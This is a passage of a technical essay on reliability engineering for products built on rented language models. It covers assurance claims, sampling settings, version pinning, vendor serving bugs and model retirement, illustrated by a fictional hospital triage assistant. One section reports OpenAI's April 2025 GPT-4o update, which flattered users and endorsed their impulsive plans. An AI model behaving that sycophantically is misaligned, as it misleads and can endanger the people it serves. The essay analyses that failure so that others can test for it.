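# Reliability engineering for systems built on large language models: how model updates, non-determinism and input sensitivity undermine assurance claims

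## What a reliability claim about a language-model component assumes

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Training fixes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Vendors such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to trained models over the internet, and many organisations build these models into their own products to sort mail, answer customers or write code alongside ordinary software. Eventually someone asks whether the product is right often enough, or safe enough, for its use.

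Reliability engineering studies whether a system performs its intended function over a stated period and under stated conditions. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply its methods to AI and warn that average accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, measures capability but does not establish reliability. One failure they cite is an airline chatbot that gave inaccurate information on bereavement fares, which led to the case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

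An organisation that wants to keep such failures below some limit makes an assurance claim: a statement, backed by evidence, that its system meets a stated level of safety or correctness in a stated use. Consider an invented example. A hospital receives messages from patients through a web portal. An assistant built on a rented language model reads each message and flags the urgent ones, so that a nurse sees them first. The hospital claims that the assistant misses fewer than 1 urgent message in 1,000. (The hospital, the assistant and all their figures are fictional.)

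### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The software around it converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, calls this loop autoregressive because each output becomes part of the next input.

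The conversion from scores to probabilities is a function called softmax, and a setting called temperature, $T$, adjusts it:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

Suppose the hospital's assistant can continue with "urgent", "routine" or "unclear", and that their scores are 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "urgent" is about 0.67. At 0.5 it rises to 0.87, and at 2 it falls to 0.51. As the temperature approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the top-scoring token, and sampling turns into greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and is therefore deterministic in theory.

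At any temperature above zero, every token keeps some probability, however badly it fits. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the effect on a long answer. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, the chance of drawing at least one in 500 steps is $1 - 0.97^{500}$, which is almost exactly 1. The model then conditions everything it writes afterwards on that token. Vendors and developers therefore often exclude the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold.

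Setting the temperature to zero, in the hope of getting one answer per question, has become a weak basis for an assurance claim. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many vendors' models, documents that Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach reports on his blog that Google's guidance for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite is similar, and warns that a program that still sends a temperature will keep receiving answers even though the setting no longer affects them.

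Even where the temperature-zero setting works, it does not make a model behave identically on every run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models as agents, which choose and carry out actions with software tools. They ran every task five times, at temperature zero wherever the vendor allowed it, and all the models often succeeded on one run of a task and failed on another. Part of the remaining variation comes from the arithmetic on the vendor's machines. Vendors offered no temperature setting for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, so those runs may also include ordinary sampling.

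### What the tests are tests of

A component's configuration is everything that determines its behaviour, including the model's weights, the hardware they run on, settings such as temperature, and the input text that a program assembles. In the invented hospital, several parties can change this configuration.

| Part of the configuration | In the hospital's assistant | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
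| Weights | The rented model | The vendor |
| Serving stack: hardware, numerical code, routing, caching | The vendor's data centres | The vendor |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, where available; reasoning effort | The hospital, within what the vendor supports |
| System prompt: standing instructions sent with each message | The definition of "urgent" | The hospital |
| Harness: software that builds prompts, keeps history and runs tools | The portal code that passes on messages and reads the flag | The hospital or its software supplier |
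| Tools | A lookup of the patient's medication | The supplier of the records system |
| Retrieved data | The current triage guideline | Clinical staff |

Test results apply only to the configuration that was tested. Pan and colleagues require measured results for the exact configuration that an organisation deploys, and retesting of any affected part after a change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Testing each component separately, including the language model, would not reveal the fault.

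Default settings are part of the configuration too. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it also changed the default level of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). A customer who had never touched that setting would have had a different configuration afterwards. Formal guarantees also depend on the configuration. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a verifier that computes bounds on the probability of model outputs, but each bound applies to the distribution defined by the decoding settings.

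### The assurance case

An outsider must be able to inspect the support for a claim like the hospital's. Engineers of aircraft, nuclear plants and railways write that support down as an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence and assumptions. The hospital's claim is the miss rate of 1 in 1,000. The evidence might be test results on old messages that two clinicians have labelled. The argument gives the reasons why those results are informative about future messages. The assumptions are statements that the argument relies on but the evidence does not establish, for example that a nurse opens a flagged message within minutes.

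*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper about robots, gives a usable specification for the top-level claim, which should identify the model versions, the range of tasks, the tools, the operating domain and the acceptable risk. The paper also warns against pooling evidence without considering whether the pieces depend on each other. If the hospital tests twice with the same labelled messages, an error in the labels affects both results, and the second test adds less evidence than it seems to.

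The assurance case is the last of eight steps in the traditional procedure for a system such as an autopilot, as described in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). Engineers first describe the environment, state what the system must do in it, analyse the hazards, write safety requirements, and check that those requirements deal with the hazards. They then specify how the system works, verify that the specification and implementation meet the requirements, and assemble the case. The paper reports that failures of modern aircraft have come from the check of requirements against hazards and the steps before it, and that no accident has come from faulty verification. It adds that many failures begin with a system boundary drawn too narrowly. For the hospital, the system therefore includes the nurse, the queue and whatever happens to a message without a flag. The same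 miss rate poses a greater risk if unflagged messages wait until Monday than if someone reads them all within the hour.

### Two views of what can be assured

Language models fit this procedure badly, and specialists disagree about how much that matters. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes two perspectives. Under the dependability perspective, which comes from critical systems, developers and assessors must understand almost completely how a system works, what its hazards are and why its safeguards hold. A component trained on examples cannot meet that standard, because its implementation is opaque and tests reach only a fraction of the situations it may face. Under the trustworthiness perspective, developers can gain some assurance for the component itself by analysing, testing, augmenting or restricting it. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both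 perspectives and place them at the ends of a spectrum, but their own work stays near the dependability end.

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) take a firmer position than before, rejecting the pursuit of "safe AI" in favour of "safe use of AI". They argue that engineers should treat the learned component as an untrusted black box and have something outside it check its outputs. They admit that when a language model performs most of a system's functions, the checker will probably need AI as well.

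The 2024 workshop paper argues that language models have no model of the world and are therefore "completely unpredictable". This is open to doubt, and the same paper allows that implicit models may emerge from training. The argument does not need so strong a premise. Even if a language model represented medicine very accurately, the hospital could not use that fact in an assurance case unless somebody could show it.

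The hospital's position is between the two perspectives. It knows its own purpose, so it can describe the environment, analyse hazards and write requirements, which the vendor of a general-purpose model cannot do for it. But it cannot explain why the model flags one message and not another. It can only test that behaviour, and tests support modest claims. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) count a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 as weak assurance in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Rabanser and colleagues note that the American aviation regulator aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

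### Repeatable, consistent, correct, safe

A hospital that tests its assistant has to decide which of four easily confused properties it is testing for. A system is repeatable if the same request to the same configuration returns the same text. It is consistent if repeated runs lead to the same outcome, even when the wording differs. It is correct if the outcome is right, and safe if the harm from its failures stays within an acceptable limit.

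Rabanser and colleagues give consistency a formula that makes the gap to correctness plain. For each task $t$ they take the share of successful runs, $\hat{p}_t$, and average over all $N$ tasks:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} (2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

A task scores 1 for consistency if the model succeeds in all five attempts or fails in all five, but only 0.36 if it succeeds in four. A model that is always wrong therefore rightly counts as perfectly consistent, since a user can at least learn to expect the failure. In the experiments, smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. The evidence is narrow, covering two benchmarks with one harness each, but it gives reason to doubt that models will automatically become consistent as they become more capable.

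A hospital assistant that reads "elephant on my chest" as a joke and answers "routine" every time is repeatable and consistent, but wrong. If it instead always flags the message but writes a new explanation on each run, its output is not repeatable, yet it still works for a nurse who needs only the flag. The explanation matters if nurses act on the stated reasons. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer after invalid reasoning as a failure of reasoning, which would be sensible in that case but strict for a bare flag.

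For safety, both Pan and colleagues and Rabanser and colleagues express risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the catastrophic harm a system does 1% of the time if it behaves well the other 99%. The hospital's claim has the same weakness because it counts a missed stroke and a missed request for an urgent prescription as one miss each.

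### The claim as a formula

Classical safety engineering prefers a yes or a no: the system meets its requirement or it does not. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports a growing recognition that systems with sampled outputs do not allow assurance in those terms. The hospital can claim a probability instead. Let $C$ be the configuration, $D$ the distribution of real inputs, and $H(x,y)$ a function that equals 1 when output $y$ to input $x$ is a harmful failure. The claim is then

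$$\Pr_{x \sim D,\; y \sim C(x)}\big[H(x,y) = 1\big] \le p \quad \text{with confidence } 1-\alpha .$$

The notation $y \sim C(x)$ means that the configuration draws its output from a range of possible outputs. Confidence of 95% means that a system with a true failure rate above $p$ would pass the hospital's test at most 5% of the time. The number of test runs this requires can be calculated statistically.

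The hospital has to define each symbol. $D$ has to be the distribution of urgent messages. If 2% of all messages are urgent, a limit of 1 miss per 1,000 messages of all kinds would let the assistant miss 5% of the urgent ones. $H$ has to include timeouts and unreadable answers, because they leave a message unflagged just as a wrong judgement does. An assistant that flags everything would satisfy the claim, so the hospital also needs a second claim that limits false alarms.

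A test never measures this probability directly. It measures how often some configuration failed, on some outputs, for some inputs. The step from there to the claim takes three assumptions:

1. The deployed configuration is the tested one.
2. The test results represent the spread of outputs that the configuration can produce.
3. The test inputs represent real inputs.

Bloomfield and Rushby's dependability report sets similar conditions for any claim of 1 in 1,000 based on tests: the tests must be drawn from real use, the test set-up must be faithful, each result must be judged correctly, and the future must resemble the past. $H$ covers how results are judged. In the hospital, this depends on the clinicians who labelled the messages, and at 1 in 1,000 a handful of wrong labels can decide the outcome. Both configuration and inputs must stay similar to the past, because a vendor can replace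 a model and patients can change how they write.

A deterministic program has no spread of outputs, so one run on an input settles what it does with that input. Suppose instead that the hospital tests its assistant on a fixed set of 1,000 urgent messages, and that the assistant misses each of ten messages on one run in ten, independently, and never misses the others. The average miss rate is 1 in 1,000. Yet a single pass through the set has a 35% chance of showing no misses ($0.9^{10}$), and an engineer who sees that result may conclude that the assistant handles all 1,000 messages. An assistant that always misses one message and never misses the rest has the same average miss rate, but every pass would show the fault. Drawing fresh messages for each test would remove the bias, but hospitals reuse labelled messages because clinicians' time is expensive. Testing at a low temperature and deploying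 at a higher one breaks the same assumption, as well as the first one.

The match between test inputs and real ones is the hardest of the three to check from inside the organisation. Staff don't write test messages the way patients write real ones. Patients misspell words, mention the symptom only in the fourth sentence, or have a daughter write for them. Rabanser and colleagues found that models differ widely in how well they handle even a paraphrased instruction, so a miss rate measured on tidy messages may not hold for the messages patients send.

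## Pinned versions and what can still change beneath them

The hospital's claim holds only while the hospital runs the configuration it tested. With a rented model, the usual safeguard is pinning. The vendor assigns an identifier to each snapshot, a model version that it presents as fixed, and the hospital's program sends that identifier with every request. The program could instead send an alias, a name that the vendor can later point to a different snapshot. Choosing between them takes one line of code, but an engineer cannot reliably tell from a name whether it is an alias or a snapshot identifier. The examples in the table come from OpenAI's *Changelog*, Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* and Google's release notes for its Gemini models.

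| Name in the request | Kind | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| `chat-latest` (OpenAI) | Alias | OpenAI changed the model behind it in June, August, October and November 2026 |
| `gpt-4o-mini-transcribe` (OpenAI) | Alias | OpenAI moved it to a snapshot of December 2025 on 13 January 2026 |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5` (Anthropic) | Alias | It leads to the newest dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 |
| `claude-sonnet-4-6` (Anthropic) | Snapshot | Anthropic promises not to change the weights |
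| `gemini-flash-latest` (Google) | Alias | Google switched it in January and May 2026 |
| `gemini-3.7-flash` (Google) | "Stable" name | Since 8 October 2026 it has led to `gemini-3.8-flash` |

### Names, dates and upgrade settings

OpenAI's `chat-latest` follows whatever model ChatGPT currently gives its paying users, and with each update OpenAI advises using another model in production. A name that includes a version number can also be moved to a different model. OpenAI released `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` on 3 March 2026 and pointed it to a newer model 13 days later. When OpenAI pointed `gpt-4o-mini-transcribe` to a newer model, it kept the older one available under a name ending in 2025-03-20, so customers could still use it.

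Whether an undated Anthropic model name is pinned depends on the model's generation. Up to the 4.5 generation, the full identifier contains a date and the short name is an alias. As of October 2025, Anthropic typically moved these aliases to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and recommended the dated names for production. From the 4.6 generation on, the undated name refers to a fixed snapshot, and Anthropic releases any updated model under a new name. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that these undated names point to the latest version.

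Google makes a weaker promise, that its stable models "usually don't change". It released `gemini-3.7-flash` as a stable model on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later it began routing requests for that name to `gemini-3.8-flash`. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a page that collects Google's announcements, lists a change of 1 December 2026 that sends requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` to `gemini-3.8-flash`, which belongs to a different product line. A further change, due on 15 December, sends requests for `gemini-4-argon` to `gemini-4-carbon`, two months after Argon's general release. Google warned that Carbon can use more tokens on reasoning and told customers to review their time limits, which matters in the hospital because a reply that arrives too late counts as a failure.

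Google Cloud, the company's service for business customers, documented a different practice in May 2026: it typically returns an error when a program requests a retired model. The error stops the assistant, and the portal can then send every message to a nurse. With rerouting, a model that the hospital has never tested would flag the messages instead. The error is better for a safety claim, provided that somebody has built the fallback to nurses.

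On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, each deployment (a customer's own instance of a model) has an upgrade setting. A standard deployment can be set to upgrade as soon as Microsoft names a new default version, to upgrade only when its current version expires, or never to upgrade, in which case it stops working when Microsoft retires the version. A customer who selects a version but ignores this setting may not have pinned it. Gusain (2024), in *Version update*, asked on Microsoft's support forum whether models update themselves, and a Microsoft employee replied that the setting defaults to upgrading with each new default version. That reply is two years old, so the hospital should check the setting on its own deployment. It can also query which version each deployment is running and record it with its test results.

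### A change of weights that users could not refuse

Programs that call a model directly can pin a version, but people who use a vendor's finished product get the model the vendor chooses. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

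In its May 2025 review, OpenAI traced the fault to a combination of training changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate agreement highly, and OpenAI concluded that the new reward signal had weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model had done well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users, though some expert testers had reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions.

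A similar test suite could fail the hospital in the same way. If a patient describes chest pain but adds that it is probably nothing, a more agreeable model might accept the patient's view and answer "routine". A test set of terse symptom descriptions would not reveal this change. Pinning the older snapshot would protect the hospital here, because the change is in the model's weights.

### Routing, arithmetic and the choice of tokens

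Even when the weights are fixed, the vendor can still change the serving stack. Anthropic states explicitly that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change under a fixed model name, and that these changes occasionally alter behaviour slightly. If a customer notices a difference in a pinned model, Anthropic considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause. Vendors have good reasons to keep working on this layer. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by optimising its serving software, and said the weights were unchanged.

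The best-documented failures at this level occurred in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped for several days. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. Each needs its own optimised code, and Anthropic aims for equal quality on all three.

The earliest fault was in routing. On 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began to reach servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming feature, inputs of up to a million tokens. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in load balancing, which distributes traffic among servers, sent more short requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one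 message misrouted. Because routing was "sticky", with follow-up requests tending to go to the same server as the original, some users received a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

For the same snapshot, the share of misrouted requests differed widely between cloud platforms. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud. Test results from one platform are therefore weak evidence of faults on another.

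A calculation with invented numbers shows what such a fault can do to the hospital's claim. Suppose that the assistant misses 0.5 urgent messages per 1,000 on the right servers and 10 per 1,000 on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate is

$$0.992 \times 0.5 + 0.008 \times 10 \approx 0.58 \text{ per } 1{,}000,$$

which is within the limit of 1. With 16% misrouted it is

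$$0.84 \times 0.5 + 0.16 \times 10 \approx 2.0 \text{ per } 1{,}000,$$

or twice the limit. The model name, the weights and the hospital's own software are the same in both cases. Sticky routing makes the fault harder to find, because a test that the hospital runs from one machine in one session may reach only good servers.

A second fault appeared on 25 August, in token generation on the TPU servers. A performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never occur in the context. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some program code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. It did not affect customers on other companies' platforms.

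The remaining fault has the longest history. Anthropic's software normally uses top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, which requires ranking the tokens by probability. A large model runs across many chips, so the chips must coordinate to produce the ranking. To save time, Anthropic used approximate top-k, a routine that quickly finds the most probable tokens but may make mistakes among the least probable ones, where they should hardly matter.

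In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler could convert some operations to 32 bits for speed. Two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token then ran at different precision, and when they disagreed, the token was dropped. Anthropic added a workaround. In late August 2025, it rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, believing it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper compiler bug that made approximate top-k return badly wrong results, though only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together).

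Losing the top token can seriously distort the output, as the hospital's three-token example from the previous section shows. At a temperature of 1, the model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.67, "routine" 0.24 and "unclear" 0.09. If "urgent" drops out, the other two share all the probability and "routine" rises to 0.73. At temperature zero the assistant would then always answer "routine", although the weights still give "urgent" the highest probability.

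Whether this bug appeared depended on unrelated factors, such as which operations ran before it and whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools, so the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as well. It then switched to exact top-k, which is slightly less efficient, without changing the model names. It noted that the switch might slightly alter which tokens pass the top-p threshold, so a few customers might want to adjust their top-p setting.

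### Why the vendor's evaluations missed it

Anthropic tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks by engineers, and it released new code to a small group of users first. Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month because the early reports looked like normal variation in user feedback.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults for several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that scores only the final answer can give full marks to a response containing a stray Thai word. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a loss of 10 percentage points on those requests would lower the overall score by 0.08 points, far too little to notice in a noisy measurement. The routing fault also depended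 on live traffic, and Anthropic was not yet running its quality evaluations continuously on production systems, though it later promised to do so.

The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports did not point to a single cause. Anthropic's privacy controls restricted engineers' access to the affected conversations. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a load-balancing change that seemed routine.

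The hospital can see its own failures more clearly than a vendor can see the failures that millions of users encounter, because it cares about one narrow task and knows the right answer for each of its labelled messages. But it would have to search for a fault without knowing when the vendor has changed something or where to look.

### Image encoding, safety filters and default settings

Some components process a request before it reaches the language model. Images, for example, pass through an encoder that turns them into numbers. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released three days earlier. OpenAI kept the models' names but recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations and retry the affected workflows.

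This was good advice, but OpenAI had not always given it. On 13 March 2026 it had corrected a small bug in the image encoder for GPT-5.4, told customers that some uses might improve, and added, "No action is required." That is adequate for a customer who only wants good answers, but an assurance case needs a new test even when the vendor expects an improvement. If patients attach photographs of rashes to their messages, a better encoder could change which messages the assistant flags as urgent, and the hospital may have tuned its threshold to the faulty version.

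The vendor can also adjust the safety filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI runs a monitor alongside supported agentic requests to GPT-6 Astra, and the monitor can stop a conversation for review. Such filters protect the public, but they can also interrupt legitimate use. Suppose a patient writes that she has taken a whole packet of sleeping tablets, and a stricter filter blocks the message. The assistant was built to flag such messages, but it returns no flag. The hospital therefore has to count refusals as failures and send the refused messages to a nurse.

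Vendors can change the default settings that apply when a request leaves a value out. On 29 May 2026 OpenAI lengthened the default retention of its prompt cache to 24 hours for customers without a zero-data-retention agreement. The cache stores intermediate results for the opening part of a prompt so that the model need not process the same text again. Longer retention should not change the answers, but it means the vendor holds material derived from patients' messages for longer, which another part of the hospital's assurance case may cover. The hospital can avoid depending on defaults by sending every setting explicitly, where the vendor allows it. This is becoming harder for sampling settings. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature or top-p value, and Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k on 21 July 2026.

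### The harness and the system prompt

A customer who calls a model directly writes the system prompt and the harness, but in a finished product the vendor writes both and can change them while the displayed model name stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes in March and April 2026. They affected the programming tool Claude Code, the office assistant Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a software kit for building agents.

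On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks. Anthropic displayed an explanation of the change inside the program and later made the setting more visible, but most users kept the default. Many found the tool less intelligent, and on 7 April Anthropic reversed the decision.

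The change of 26 March was meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps earlier reasoning in the history as a record of why the model made each edit. The new code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made it repeat the deletion on every later turn, keeping only the most recent block. The model had less and less of its earlier reasoning to work from, and users saw repetition, forgetfulness and odd choices of tools. The deletions also made the cached prompts useless, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits unusually fast.

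That code had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It failed only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments masked the bug inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. When Anthropic later gave its own models the faulty code to review, with the surrounding code as context, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

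Finally, on 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations while removing individual lines of the prompt, and one evaluation showed a drop of 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April. The result shows that an instruction about style can affect code quality, and that whether Anthropic noticed depended on which evaluations it ran, but a single unnamed evaluation is a poor estimate of what users lost.

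Anthropic reports that its API, through which programs call the models directly, was not affected. The weights never changed, so pinning them would have done nothing for Claude Code users. It would probably have helped to set the reasoning effort explicitly and to keep Claude Code at an older version, which is possible because Anthropic distributes it in numbered releases. A developer building a program on the Agent SDK may assume that it is as stable as the API, but part of the harness still comes from Anthropic.

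Vendors increasingly sell the harness together with the model. In September 2026 OpenAI opened its Agents API, in which it manages the harness, and on 30 October it changed how the service condenses long histories by default. In November it released healthcare configurations that pair a model with a harness for clinical questions and a dedicated index of medical sources for web searches. These might suit the hospital well, but they would move the harness and the retrieved data from the hospital's side of the configuration to the vendor's. The index would also need regular updates to remain useful.

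### What the vendors promise

Customers who notice a decline often suspect that the vendor has quietly substituted a cheaper model or reduced the computation per answer. Anthropic has denied this twice, writing in 2025 that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load" and in 2026 that "we never intentionally degrade our models."

There is some reason to believe these statements. Both postmortems describe embarrassing errors in enough detail for other engineers to follow, and these errors account for many of the symptoms that users reported. But the company investigated itself, and customers cannot inspect its servers. The statements are also narrower than they may sound. Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort in Claude Code to gain speed, knowing that its tests showed slightly lower intelligence. This is compatible with the 2026 statement only if "our models"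 excludes the products built on them. With approximate top-k, Anthropic also deliberately gave up some accuracy for speed, although it expected no visible loss.

A vendor's intentions matter less to an assurance case than its customers tend to think. A missed message endangers the hospital's patients just as much if it results from an honest mistake in load balancing. The hospital can't base a numerical claim on a promise of good faith, but it can use a specific commitment, such as Anthropic's promise to keep the weights behind a model name unchanged, and should cite that commitment as an assumption, with its exceptions.

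### Running the weights on one's own machines

An organisation that needs a firmer pin can run its own copy of an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for download. If it rents the model from a cloud provider instead, the provider controls the serving stack and decides when to retire the model. Microsoft, for example, retired the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 on its service in favour of Llama 3.3, although anyone with a copy of the older weights could keep using them.

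If the hospital runs the model itself, it can store the weight files and check them against a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the files do. It can also preserve the tokeniser that splits text into tokens, the template that formats each prompt, the inference software, the compiler and the drivers, and buy spare processors of the same type. Here too, it has to specify an exact version when it first downloads the model. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, a repository name gives the current files by default, so getting the same files each time requires the identifier of a particular revision.

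Self-hosting keeps more of the configuration constant than pinning any hosted model does. Answers can still vary, because results can depend on which requests the machine processes together. Existing bugs also remain, and one that appears only at certain batch sizes could escape the hospital's tests and emerge later when the system is busy. Anthropic worked on its compiler bug with the engineers who maintain the compiler, but a hospital's software team is unlikely to have that kind of help. Many organisations also compress the weights to lower numerical precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. The compressed model needs its own tests, since published benchmark results usually describe the original.

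The hospital also cannot freeze everything for years. Drivers and server software need security updates, and processors fail or are discontinued. Each update or replacement changes the configuration, much as a vendor's update would. But the hospital knows about the change beforehand, so it can run its labelled messages through both the old and new versions and keep the old one in service until it has the results.

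## Why a better model can break a working application

A hospital that stores its own copy of a model's weights decides when to replace them. If it rents the model, it can stay on a pinned version only until the vendor retires that snapshot. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants and image generators, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. It may withdraw a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for all publicly released models.

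The last column of the table shows the number of full months between the date in the snapshot's identifier, which is usually close to its release date, and its shutdown.

| Snapshot | Stated minimum notice | Announced | Shutdown | Days of notice | Age in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 6 months | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 92 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 months | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 92 | 21 |
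| GPT-5 | 6 months | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 183 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 60 days | 30 Jun 2025 | 5 Jan 2026 | 189 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 60 days | 5 Jun 2026 | 5 Aug 2026 | 61 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 days | 30 Sep 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 61 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 days | 23 Nov 2026 | 22 Jan 2027 | 60 | 14 |

OpenAI gave about three months' notice before retiring GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and gives no reason in its list of dates. Whenever Anthropic announced a retirement date in 2026, it gave 60 to 62 days' notice. It also publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each active model, which for Claude Sonnet 5.5 is 28 September 2027. The hospital should expect to repeat its safety tests on a new model every year or two, with as little as two months to do so, a period that for Opus 4.5 includes Christmas and New Year.

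Some customers can keep using a retired model for a while. Anthropic's retirement dates do not apply to Amazon Bedrock or the Google-managed Claude service, and both still offered Claude Sonnet 4 after Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* listed it as retired on Anthropic's own API. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its shutdown date.

A provider can change a model's shutdown date after announcing it. *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces an email giving 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for a speech model, `gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20`. Users objected that the newer snapshot did not follow instructions properly. The model disappeared from the official list and later returned, and OpenAI now gives its shutdown date as 6 January 2027. A hospital can check for such changes automatically, because OpenAI's API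 can return a shutdown date for each model.

Providers can retire fine-tuned models and the tools for training and testing them, as well as the original snapshot. Fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further on their own examples, shut down with the model they are based on. OpenAI will stop accepting new self-service fine-tuning jobs after 6 January 2027, so a customer may be unable to train a replacement there. It also plans to shut down its evaluation dashboard on 30 November 2026, so an organisation that keeps its tests there will have to move them as well as its model.

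### Negative flips

The recommended replacement is usually a more capable model, and it may well have a higher average score on the hospital's own test. Suppose the assistant also sorts messages by department, and on 1,000 labelled messages the old model is right 90% of the time and the new one 92%. The new model sorts 20 more messages correctly overall, but the hospital can't tell from these averages whether it missorts messages that the old model sorted correctly.

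A negative flip is a test item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan and colleagues (2021) introduced the negative flip rate in *Positive-Congruent Training*, a paper on image classifiers. For $N$ items $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$,

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{old}(x_i)=y_i \ \text{and}\ \text{new}(x_i)\neq y_i\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The positive flip rate, PFR, counts the items that change from wrong to right. Suppose that 3% of all the messages newly fail:

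| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 870 | 30 |
| **Old model wrong** | 50 | 50 |

The old model's correct answers are the first row, 870 + 30, and the new model's are the first column, 870 + 50. Subtracting one from the other cancels the 870 that both got right, which leaves

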